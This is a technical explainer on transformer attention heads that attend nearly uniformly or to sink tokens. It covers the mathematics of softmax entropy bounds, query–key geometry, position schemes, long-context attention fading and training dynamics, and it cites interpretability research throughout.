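# Attention heads that spread their attention evenly: how they arise and whether they are idle

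## What does an attention head do, and what would it mean for one to be idle?

An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another within a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. BERT-base, an early and much-studied language model, has 144 heads, and Mistral-7B has 1,024. A head's attention map is a grid of weights that shows how much each position draws on every other. Some maps are easy to interpret. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found a head that links direct objects to their verbs. Other maps look empty, either because the head spreads its weight almost evenly over all the positions it can attend to or because nearly all the weight falls on a token with no content, such as the marker at the start of the text. Some heads with empty-looking maps do nothing, but the map alone is not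 enough to establish that a particular head is idle.

### The parts of a head

Before a transformer processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, gives the example of "interpretability", which becomes the tokens "interpret" and "ability". Some tokens stand for no text. A beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token goes in front of the text, and padding tokens fill out short inputs so that all inputs in a batch have the same length.

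The model represents the token at each position as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In a typical layer, attention heads run in parallel and each adds its own output to the stream. Then an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, adds another. Only the heads carry information between positions.

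To do this, a head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices. The results are a query (what the token looks for), a key (what other tokens match it on) and a value (what it passes on). The score for two positions is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, $d$. A function called softmax then takes the exponential of every score and divides it by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix. For position $i$ attending to positions $j$:

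$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The sums stop at $i$ because models that generate text have a causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to it. BERT and most vision transformers have no causal mask. Software usually masks padding tokens too.

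Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and that the value and output matrices affect the result only through theirs, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, while the OV matrix determines what it writes when it attends there. Two heads with the same QK matrix and the same input therefore have identical attention maps, but one may write a large vector and the other nothing.

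### Four tokens, two maps

Suppose a text has four tokens, starting with BOS, and their values are (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). For simplicity, assume the output matrix leaves vectors unchanged, so the head writes the weighted average of these values at the fourth position.

If all four scores are equal, each token has a weight of 1/4 and the output is the mean of the values, (2, 2). If all the weight is on BOS, the output is (0, 0). Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so it can only approach this second case. If the score for BOS is 10 higher than the others, BOS has 99.99 percent of the weight and the output is about (0.0004, 0.0004). Neither head picks out any word in the text, but the first adds an average of the context to the residual stream, while the second adds almost nothing.

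Different values can reverse this, so either attention map can produce a large output or none. If BOS has the value (3, −1), the head that attends only to BOS writes (3, −1) at every position. If the four values are (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), the head that attends evenly writes (0, 0), because the values cancel.

When no earlier token matches the query, a head must still put its weight somewhere, because its attention weights must sum to one. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) argued that much of this weight falls on the first few tokens because almost every position can attend to them. They called these tokens attention sinks.

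Some newer designs relax the rule. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) sets out, each head has a learned number, and its exponential joins the total by which softmax divides:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l} + e^{\text{sink}}}$$

If the four scores in the example are all 0 and the learned number is 10, the four real tokens share less than 0.02 percent of the weight. The output is then close to zero, and no token has to receive the remaining weight. Gated attention instead multiplies the head's finished output by a factor between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this removes attention sinks, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

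It is less clear how well the learned number works. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when it was tried, the first token remained the main sink in several heads, and the final design leaves it out. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), which also finds BOS sinks in GPT-OSS, suggests that these sinks may persist because the learned number has no value vector. It lets a head write nothing but not a fixed vector, while a real first token allows both. If this hypothesis is right, attention to an empty token might serve more than one purpose.

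### Why the map is not enough

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) rewrote a head's output as a sum with one term per source token. Each term is the attention weight times the token's vector after the value and output matrices have transformed it. A token with a weight near one therefore contributes almost nothing if its transformed vector has a length near zero. In BERT, they found that the separator token [SEP] receives a great deal of attention, but its transformed vector tends to be shorter when its weight is larger, which offsets the weight.

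It is still easy to make the mistake of inferring that a head is idle from its attention map alone. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, sorts the heads of the BLOOM language models by the share of their attention on the first token and by how widely they spread the rest. Schallon labels heads with more than 95 percent on the first token "functionally inert". The label may be correct for those heads, which number three of the 384 in one model. But both measures come from the attention map, and a head with the same map could be adding a large fixed vector at every position.

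The opposite mistake is to treat even attention as neutral, as if a head with no preference made no difference. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, ran a useful check on Mistral-7B. He took the weight that heads had placed on sinks and spread it uniformly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the two layers he reports, this did more damage than deleting the heads' output altogether. An average that the rest of the model does not expect is worse than silence. (Oskin also calls 1,005 of the model's 1,024 heads "diffuse", but he means that no single operation, such as attending to the previous token, accounts for most of their attention. A diffuse head in the sense used here is one with close to uniform weights.)

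### Four kinds of output

Classifying heads by what they write is more informative. A head's output may be negligible, meaning that it barely changes the residual stream. Clark and colleagues called this a no-op when they proposed that BERT's heads attend to [SEP] where their usual function does not apply. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, note that a head can spread its weight over several tokens and still write almost nothing if all of those tokens' values are tiny. Values can also cancel each other out, which becomes more likely over long contexts. If $n$ values point in unrelated directions, the length of their average shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an even average over 100 tokens is about a tenth as long as a typical value.

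Cancellation is much less use to a head that attends to one token. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if a sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight and the output is no longer than $\delta$, the sink's value $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value in the context. With 95 percent of the weight on the sink and an output of exactly zero, the sink's value can be at most one nineteenth as long as the longest.

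A head can also write the same vector whatever the text. It then acts as a bias, a fixed quantity that later layers may depend on. In a causal language model, a head does this if it puts all its weight on BOS. BOS is the same token in every text and can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer, and the value the head computes from it, are the same in every text. The attention map doesn't show whether the constant the head writes is close to zero.

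A diffuse head is more likely to write a slowly varying summary of the context. With perfectly even weights, the average $m_i$ at position $i$ changes with the next token's value $v_{i+1}$ according to

$$m_{i+1} = m_i + \frac{v_{i+1} - m_i}{i+1}$$

so the thousandth token moves the average by only a thousandth of the distance between them. Such an output hardly differs between neighbouring positions, but it does differ between a legal contract and a recipe, because the two texts contain different words. This is what separates it from a bias.

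The remaining case is a selective output, which depends on particular tokens at particular places. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. The head also connects the pieces of long words, and it connects "776" to "1" in the year 1776. A researcher who tested it only on text with line breaks would have missed the other two behaviours.

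A head is idle if removing its output has almost no effect on the model on the inputs tested. Two common ways to remove the output are zero ablation, which replaces it with zero, and mean ablation, which replaces it with the head's average output over many inputs. If the output is negligible, neither method has much effect. If it is constant, zero ablation may do serious harm, but mean ablation will do none because the replacement is identical to the original. If the model uses the output as a summary of the context, both methods should do harm, since even the average output doesn't reflect the current text. For a selective head, the result depends on whether the test data include inputs on which it is active.

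### Two meanings of "broadcast"

Papers on this subject use "broadcast" for two different operations. In *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back with Uniform Attention* (2022), a study of image models, it means adding the average of all tokens to each token. The study's Context Broadcasting module, which has no learned parameters, replaces each token's vector $x_i$ with the midpoint between $x_i$ and the mean of all the vectors. It raised one model's ImageNet classification accuracy from 79.9 to 80.5 percent. For Fesser and colleagues, a broadcast head is one in which many positions attend to a single sink whose value vector has ordinary size, so the head copies that token's content to all those positions.

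Without a causal mask, a head that attends evenly to all tokens and a head that attends to the same single token from every position both give every position nearly the same vector, even though their attention maps are opposites. "Broadcast" is therefore best defined by the output, as writing nearly the same non-negligible vector to many positions, with a note on whether that vector is an average over tokens or a copy from one.

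The causal mask limits what copying can achieve. In the image models that Fesser and colleagues examine, a sink can gather information from the whole image and then pass it on. In a causal model, the BOS token can't gather information from the tokens after it, so copying it yields a bias. To spread information about the whole context, a head in such a model has to collect it from later tokens.

### Three readings

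On the first reading, quiet heads are inactive, meaning that training has left them with no function and the model would perform as well without them. This predicts a negligible output on every kind of text, which is a stronger condition than being inactive on a particular input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues choose which heads to switch off separately for each input, so a head they count as inactive on one question may be active on the next.

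That possibility is the basis of the second reading, that quiet heads become active only on certain inputs. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head active for a token when it contributes significantly to that token's residual stream, and dormant when its contribution is minimal. Their main example is a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Removing such a head should be harmless on most inputs but make the model's predictions much worse on a few.

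Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, shows why a head of this type would need a sink. In his artificial task, a trigger token appears at a random position. The model must output the mean of the tokens up to that point, excluding BOS, at the trigger and zero everywhere else. These are in effect the two outputs of the four-token example, but here the same model must produce both. Ran-Milo proves that a single softmax layer can do this with vanishing error only if it places nearly all its weight on BOS at every position without the trigger. This is because the layer uses the same value matrix for both outputs. If it gave ordinary tokens real weight where the output should be zero, their values would have to be close to zero, which would leave nothing to average at the trigger. Attention without the sum-to-one rule can solve the task with no sink.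 The theorem does not show that trained models contain many heads of this type, and for models with several layers it guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position.

The third reading is default averaging, in which the head normally attends evenly and later parts of the model use the average it writes. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, argues that six broadly attending heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small (2019) work this way. Together they supply something close to a linear summary of the surrounding text, and one of the neurons that receive it distinguishes Commonwealth from American spelling. If this reading holds for a head, removing it should make the model's predictions slightly worse on almost every text, whether or not a particular trigger is present.

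More than one reading can apply to the same head. Ran-Milo's task requires a head that averages when it is active and attends to a sink when it is not. Anyone who saw its attention map only on text without triggers would take it for an inactive head.

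## How do near-constant scores or tiny queries make attention uniform?

A head attends evenly from a given position when its scores there are nearly equal, whatever their size. Scores of 0, 0 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 20, 20 and 20, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by the same factor. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that the differences between scores fully determine attention.

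### From the range of the scores to the weights

Let $D$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest score over $n$ keys. The largest weight has $e^{s_{\max}}$ in its numerator, and each of the $n$ terms in its denominator is at least $e^{s_{\min}}$, so the weight can't exceed $e^D/n$. The same argument turned round gives a floor for the smallest weight:

$$\frac{e^{-D}}{n} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; \frac{e^{D}}{n}$$

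Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove this bound in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* as a step toward a result about long inputs, discussed below.

Entropy puts the evenness of all the weights into one number. It is $H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$, and its maximum, $\log n$, belongs to perfectly uniform weights. To see how far a head falls short of that, multiply all its scores by a factor $t$ that rises from 0 to 1. At $t=0$ the weights are uniform, and at $t=1$ they are the head's own. Write $V(t)$ for the variance of the scores when each key counts in proportion to its weight at that $t$. Then

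$$\log n - H = \int_0^1 t\,V(t)\,dt \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{8}$$

The equality comes from the function $K(t)=\log\big(\tfrac1n\sum_j e^{t s_j}\big)$. Its second derivative is $V(t)$, and the entropy shortfall is $K'(1)-K(1)$. The inequality holds because numbers in an interval of length $D$ have variance at most $D^2/4$, and the integral of $t$ from 0 to 1 is one half. When $D$ is small, the weights change little as $t$ rises, so $V(t)$ stays close to the ordinary variance of the scores and the shortfall is about half that variance.

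The range itself depends on the query and the keys. Two scores at position $i$ differ by $q_i\cdot(k_j-k_l)/\sqrt d$, and a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so

$$D \;\le\; \frac{\lVert q_i\rVert \,\max_{j,l}\lVert k_j-k_l\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

Suppose a head has dimension 64, the query has length 0.5, the largest distance between any two keys is 4, and there are 100 tokens. Then $D$ is at most $0.5 \times 4/8 = 0.25$. Every weight is between 0.78 and 1.28 percent, compared with 1 percent if attention were uniform. The entropy is within 0.008 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) of its maximum of 4.605, so the normalised entropy is at least 0.998.

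Some real heads come closer still. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of code to two Gemma models from 2024 and measured the range of the scores in every head. In Gemma 7B, the smallest range was 0.09, which keeps every weight within 10 percent of $1/n$. The largest was 32.74 and the average was 5.82. In Gemma 2B, the smallest range was 2.28, enough for one weight to be almost ten times another. These measurements show that near-constant scores occur, but not how many heads have them, because they come from a single input and the paper gives only the extremes and the average.

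### Four routes to a small range

A near-zero QK matrix is the most thorough way to make attention uniform. Without biases or position terms, the difference between token $i$'s scores for tokens $j$ and $l$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}(x_j-x_l)/\sqrt d$, where $x$ is a token's vector as the head receives it. If $W_{QK}$ is close to zero, so is this difference, for every token of every text.

How close is close enough depends on the length of the inputs. Llama-type models, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe them, rescale each vector before the attention heads read it, so that its length is the square root of its number of entries. With 4,096 entries the length is 64, and two inputs can be up to 128 apart. To guarantee $D \le 0.25$ for any such input in a head of dimension 128, the QK matrix must not stretch any vector by a factor of more than about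 0.00035. Real inputs seldom line up with the worst direction, so a larger matrix may still give even attention in practice. (Why training would leave a matrix that small is a separate question.)

Alternatively, the query may be tiny at only one token. The rescaling rules out a short input vector as the cause, so the input must point in a direction that the query matrix maps nearly to zero. There are many such directions, because a matrix that turns 4,096 entries into 128 sends at least 3,968 dimensions to zero. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, describe the length of the query as an inverse temperature for its row of scores. Doubling the length doubles every difference between scores at that position without affecting other positions. A head can therefore average the context at a comma and pick out a single word at the noun that follows.

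The keys may also be nearly identical on a given text. Attention is then uniform for every query on that text, even if the keys are long and the scores large, but the keys may differ more on another text. Keys of different lengths can't be identical, and *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) found that key lengths in Qwen2.5-7B vary widely within each layer. But the measurement pools all the heads in a layer, so some of the variation may be between heads, and the keys within any one head could be more alike.

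The last route to uniform attention is a query at right angles to the differences between the keys. This works even if the query is long and the keys are dissimilar. Suppose the keys are (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (5, 1) and the query is (0, 10). The keys differ only in their first entry, which the query multiplies by zero, so all three scores are equal and each key gets a third of the weight. Changing the query to (1, 10) turns it by less than six degrees, but the weights become 20, 0.3 and 80 percent. A small change of input can therefore make a head that relies on this kind of uniformity selective.

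In a head without biases or position terms, a near-zero QK matrix is enough to make attention independent of content, but attention at a particular token can be uniform without one. All four routes can produce an even row in the attention map. Telling them apart requires the head's weights, or its scores at other tokens and on other texts.

### Biases and position schemes

Many older models add a learned constant vector, a bias, to every query and every key. The dot product then has three parts:

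$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_K x_j + b_K) = \underbrace{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}_{\text{both tokens}} + \underbrace{b_Q\cdot W_K x_j}_{\text{source token only}} + \underbrace{(W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot b_K}_{\text{same for every key}}$$

The last part adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels in the softmax, and the key bias has no effect on the attention weights. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) tested this on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model in the BERT line. When all the key biases were replaced with random numbers between −5 and 5, the model's accuracy on a sentiment test stayed at 96.4 percent. Doing the same to the query biases reduced it to 70.1 percent.

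That second result follows from the middle part, which remains even if the QK matrix is zero. The current token then has no influence on where the head attends, but some source tokens still get more weight than others. They are the same tokens at every position, so the attention map has vertical stripes. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) deliberately built such a term into image models by adding to each score a number computed from the source token alone. The exponential of that number acts as a gate on the token, shared by all queries. After fine-tuning, the added number came close to the average score that each token received from all queries, especially in deeper layers, where the maps of ordinary image models also tend towards vertical lines.

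A model without bias parameters can produce the same stripes if its token vectors share a constant component, because the query matrix turns that component into a constant query. The QK matrix is then not near zero, and inspecting it would reveal the preference, which it would not do if the preference came from an explicit query bias.

Position schemes break the link in a different way. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token at the start, so information about position reaches the scores through the query and key matrices, and a zero query removes it along with everything else. ALiBi and T5 put position into the scores directly, after the dot product. ALiBi subtracts an amount proportional to the distance between the two tokens, at a rate $m$ fixed for each head, and T5 adds a learned number for each range of distances. When the content scores are zero, only these terms are left.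 *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) treats position encoding as a prior over positions, and in those terms a head with no content scores attends according to its prior. (Interpretability researchers call the position-only pattern a positional kernel.)

With ALiBi, a head with zero content scores ignores content completely, but how evenly it spreads its attention depends on the rate $m$. With $m = 1/2$, it puts 39 percent of its weight on the current token in any long text, so its attention is not diffuse. With $m = 1/256$ and 100 tokens, the scores span 0.39 and have a variance of 0.013, so the entropy is only about 0.006 nats below its maximum.

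Rotary embeddings, which Llama, Qwen and many other current models use, rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position before the dot product. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so a zero query stays zero, all its scores are zero, and the weights are exactly uniform. A tiny query also keeps $D$ small, but the relevant spread is now that of the rotated keys, and this spread can be up to twice the length of the longest key.

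The other ways to get uniform attention are harder under rotation. Identical keys at different positions point in different directions once rotated, so they no longer guarantee equal scores. The QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ also no longer determines the scores by itself, because a rotation $R_{j-i}$ comes between its two factors: the score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K x_j/\sqrt d$. If $W_Q$ writes only to one coordinate of a rotated pair and $W_K$ only to the other, $W_Q^\top W_K$ is zero, but a quarter turn aligns them and the scores can be nonzero. The head ignores content at all distances only if $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$ stays near zero for every rotation.

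The key bias no longer cancels either. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calls key biases irrelevant in any softmax head, but the argument depends on every key receiving the same added vector. If the model adds the bias before it rotates the keys, the bias points in a different direction at each position and adds a preference for certain distances. Namazifar and colleagues ran their tests on models without rotary embeddings.

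One comparison suggests that these position terms affect how widely trained heads spread their attention. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) examines models in which half the heads in a layer use rotary embeddings and the other half have no position encoding. On books, the heads without position encoding had higher attention entropy. Since the two kinds of head were trained together, the difference could also arise from specialisation, with the rotary heads handling short-range attention.

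### Query–key normalisation

Tiny queries are not available to every model. Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 normalise their queries and keys before the dot product, mainly to keep training stable, a technique that goes back to *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020). In the form that *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) sets out, the query becomes

$$\hat q_i = \frac{q_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{m} q_{im}^2+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma$$

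Here $\gamma$ is a learned vector of gains, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Keys go through the same step with their own gains. If all gains are 1, every query and key has length $\sqrt d$, and the score is $\sqrt d$ times the cosine of the angle between them.

In the earlier example, normalisation stretches the query from length 0.5 to length 8. The keys are also 8 long and can be up to 16 apart, so the bound on $D$ rises from 0.25 to 16. The only exception is a query small enough for $\epsilon$ to dominate, which for $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ means entries of around 0.001 or less.

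Uniform attention must then come from small gains or from the angles. With gains of 1 and a head dimension of 64, a score range of 0.25 requires all the cosines to lie within about 0.03 of one another. If the keys point in random directions, the cosines vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 1/8. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1, which leaves the entropy roughly half a nat below its maximum. Over 100 tokens, that is a normalised entropy of 0.89, so the attention is fairly diffuse but well short of uniform.

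Tao and colleagues point out that all tokens share the gains, so the gains can't make the query small at one token and large at the next. They may also be unable to flatten one head without flattening the others in its layer. *QK-Normed MLA* notes that common implementations share one set of gains among all the heads of a layer, whereas Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, describe a version with separate gains for each head. Where the heads share gains, a single diffuse head has to rely on the angles.

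In Olmo 2 and 3, a head's query can still be tiny even though the models normalise queries. They normalise the queries of all heads in a layer together, as one long vector, before splitting it up. This fixes only the combined length, so one head's query can be tiny if the other heads' queries make up nearly all of that length.

Models without normalisation use the key lengths that it would remove. Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between different texts in models with 190 million parameters, keeping each key's direction. The prediction loss rose by 0.188 in the standard model and by 0.00012 in the normalised one. They did not run this test on query lengths, which matter for tiny queries.

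Studies disagree on whether normalisation makes heads more or less diffuse overall. Yang and colleagues (2025) found higher attention entropy in models with it. Bertsch and colleagues trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data and found that those with normalisation had lower entropy and weaker attention sinks. Either result is mathematically possible, because normalisation rules out both the shortest queries, which flatten attention, and the longest, which sharpen it.

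### Why selective heads turn diffuse on long inputs

All the routes so far lead to even attention by shrinking the differences between scores. A head can also become diffuse while those differences stay the same, simply because the context grows. Suppose one key scores 5 higher than all the others, which score the same. Its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

| Tokens in context | Weight of the favoured key | Normalised entropy |
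|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.99 |

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) uses the same advantage of 5 to illustrate "attention fading". To keep half the weight among $n$ tokens, the favoured key needs an advantage of $\log(n-1)$, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 9.2 for 10,000.

At 10,000 tokens, the entropy is almost the same as the tiny-query head's, but the favoured key still has 148 times the weight of any other. If the other 9,999 values point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their average is about a hundredth as long as a typical value. The favoured key's value, with a weight of 1.5 percent, then contributes more than all the others combined. Real values share some directions and cancel less completely, but a head with nearly uniform attention over a long text can still have an output that depends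 noticeably on one token.

Veličković and colleagues prove that this fading is unavoidable in a broad class of transformers. With a finite vocabulary, the possible inputs form a bounded set. Continuous layers and weighted averages keep it bounded, so the scores differ by at most some fixed $D$, whatever the length of the text. Every weight is then at most $e^D/n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

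The theorem constrains some heads less than others. At the average range in Gemma 7B, no token can hold more than 1 percent of the weight once the context passes about 34,000 tokens. For the head with a range of 32.74, that length is more than $10^{16}$ tokens, far beyond any context in use. The theorem does not apply to ALiBi heads, because their penalty grows without limit as distance increases.

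In a small experiment in the same paper, a network with one attention head learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6 percent on sets of 16 to 53.8 percent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 percent on sets of 16,384, while its attention weights spread towards uniform. Sharpening the softmax according to its entropy raised the last two figures only to 57.7 and 14.0 percent, so the spreading can't be the whole explanation. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, identifies another cause in networks of this kind. The scores they learn have errors of a few thousandths of the range of the items. Errors that small don't matter among 16 items, but among thousands the top items are so nearly tied that the errors can put the wrong one first.

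To isolate fading, Mohsenvand set a layer's weights by hand so that the right answer always scored highest by a fixed margin. The task, taken from the card game SET, was to decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a third. With the sharpness tuned for 8 cards, the layer began to fail at 48. When he let the sharpness grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs, it made no errors up to 364 cards, the largest table he tried. Layers that he trained on 8 cards behaved similarly. At 364 cards they were right 72.0 percent of the time, and multiplying their scores by 8, with no other change, raised this to 99.7 percent, which shows that the scores already favored the right cards.

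Language models show the effect too. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. Beyond about 2,400 tokens, its attention entropy and prediction error began to rise together. Multiplying all attention scores by 1.2 cut its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on books at 4,096 tokens from 327 to 16, close to the 14.6 it had at its training length. Since nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that the spread of attention caused the errors. When they fitted a separate multiplier for each head, the heads with the most concentrated attention in a layer tended to get the largest ones, which would make sense if diffuse heads have little focus to lose. No single multiplier helped a comparable rotary model, which also has to process positions that didn't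 occur in its training.

Newer designs include this correction. Nakanishi multiplies every score by $s\log n$, where $s$ is a number that each head learns. A key then keeps nearly all the weight at any length if its score exceeds every other score by more than $1/s$. If all the scores lie within $1/s$ of one another, every weight still goes to zero as $n$ grows. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compares three options for retrieving facts from long texts. A multiplier that grows logarithmically with position did best, a constant one helped somewhat, and leaving the scores unchanged did worst.

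Theorists have disagreed about how fast the multiplier on the scores should grow with the number of tokens, $n$. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyse a model in which each token has a score of 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other token, all multiplied by $\gamma\log n$. As $n$ grows, the weights become uniform if $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, and each token ends up attending only to itself if $\gamma$ is above it. Work that assumes random, normally distributed scores arrives at $\sqrt{\log n}$ instead, and YaRN, a widely used method for extending context, in effect uses $(\log n)^2$.

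Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the disagreement to the number of close competitors. Let $N(t)$ be the number of keys, including the top one, that score within $t$ of the top. The multiplier at which attention changes from diffuse to concentrated is of the order of

$$\Lambda = \sup_{t>0}\frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

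If one key leads all the others by the same margin $\Delta$, the required multiplier is $\log n/\Delta$, as in the example above. A smaller multiplier is enough if scores become sparser near the maximum, as they do when normally distributed, but the multiplier must rise faster if the leading margin shrinks as the text grows. They found no universal rate in their tests. For Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its training length, the best power of $\log n$ was between 2 and 2.5. For a small GPT model that learned its own multipliers, the power was 0.4 to 0.5, although their fit, unlike Nakanishi's, did not include an additive constant, which may explain part of the difference from his result.

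Multiplying the scores is also a way to distinguish the two kinds of diffuse head. In the 10,000-token example, doubling the scores raises the favoured key's weight from 1.5 to 69 percent. But if a head's scores span only 0.25, doubling them leaves its entropy within 0.03 nats of the maximum at any sequence length.

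## Why would training leave a head's query–key matrix near zero?

Most heads attend almost evenly before training because their query and key weights start small. A head whose QK matrix never grows will therefore keep attending almost evenly, even if nothing shrinks the matrix.

In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) trained language models of 125 million parameters whose weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02. (This is not the Kobayashi group that studied BERT's separator token.) Each head reads vectors of 756 entries, each of typical size 1, so the entries of the first queries and keys have a standard deviation of about 0.55, and the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3. Attention therefore starts almost even, with an entropy about 0.05 nats below its maximum, or a normalised entropy of 0.99 over 756 tokens. Larger starting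 weights make the initial attention less even.

### The signal that makes a head selective

Training changes each score according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss (the model's prediction error) rises as the score rises. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this gradient for a single head that feeds the model's prediction directly. The formula holds for any head if $g_i$ stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position $i$:

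$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\; g_i^\top W_O\Big(v_j - \sum_l a_{il}\,v_l\Big)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so a token's score rises if moving the output from the current average towards that token's value would lower the loss. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) independently derives the same formula and compares it to reinforcement learning, where each key is an action whose reward counts only relative to the average.

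When attention is uniform over $n$ tokens, every weight is $1/n$ and the formula becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac1n\; g_i^\top W_{OV}\,(x_j-\bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the $n$ token vectors. Take the earlier example with the values (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), and suppose the loss would fall by 1 for each unit that the first entry of the output rises. The gradient is −0.5 for the two tokens whose first entry is 4 and +0.5 for the other two, so training raises the scores of the first pair and lowers those of the second.

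The OV matrix multiplies the whole expression, so a head that writes little also gets little training signal about where to attend. The signal is also weak if $g_i$ is small, for example because another head already supplies what this one could add.

The factor $1/n$ needs more care, because the query collects the gradients of all $n$ scores. Suppose that $m$ of the tokens would each help by the same amount $B$ and the rest would make no difference. The gradient on the query is then

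$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i} = -\frac{B}{\sqrt d}\cdot\frac{m}{n}\,\big(\bar k_{\text{help}}-\bar k\big)$$

where $\bar k_{\text{help}}$ is the average key of the helpful tokens and $\bar k$ the average of all keys. One helpful token among 10 gives a hundred times the signal of one among 1,000, but if half the tokens help, the length of the text makes no difference. Long contexts therefore hold back a head that would have to find a single word far more than a head that would learn to prefer content words to punctuation.

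Training amplifies small differences in attention. As a token gains weight, the factor $a_{ij}$ in its gradient grows, and its value adapts to the positions that attend to it, which makes it more useful to them. Agarwal and colleagues call this a feedback loop. It may widen the gap between heads that learn to select particular tokens early on and heads that don't.

### Why zero is a resting point

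The gradient on a score reaches the weights through the query and key matrices. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the QK matrix as a whole:

$$G = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}\,x_i x_j^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = W_K\,G^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K} = W_Q\,G$$

Each matrix appears in the other's gradient. If both are zero, both gradients are zero, and gradient descent leaves them there however useful selective attention would be. (Learned query and key biases, where a model has them, can break the deadlock.)

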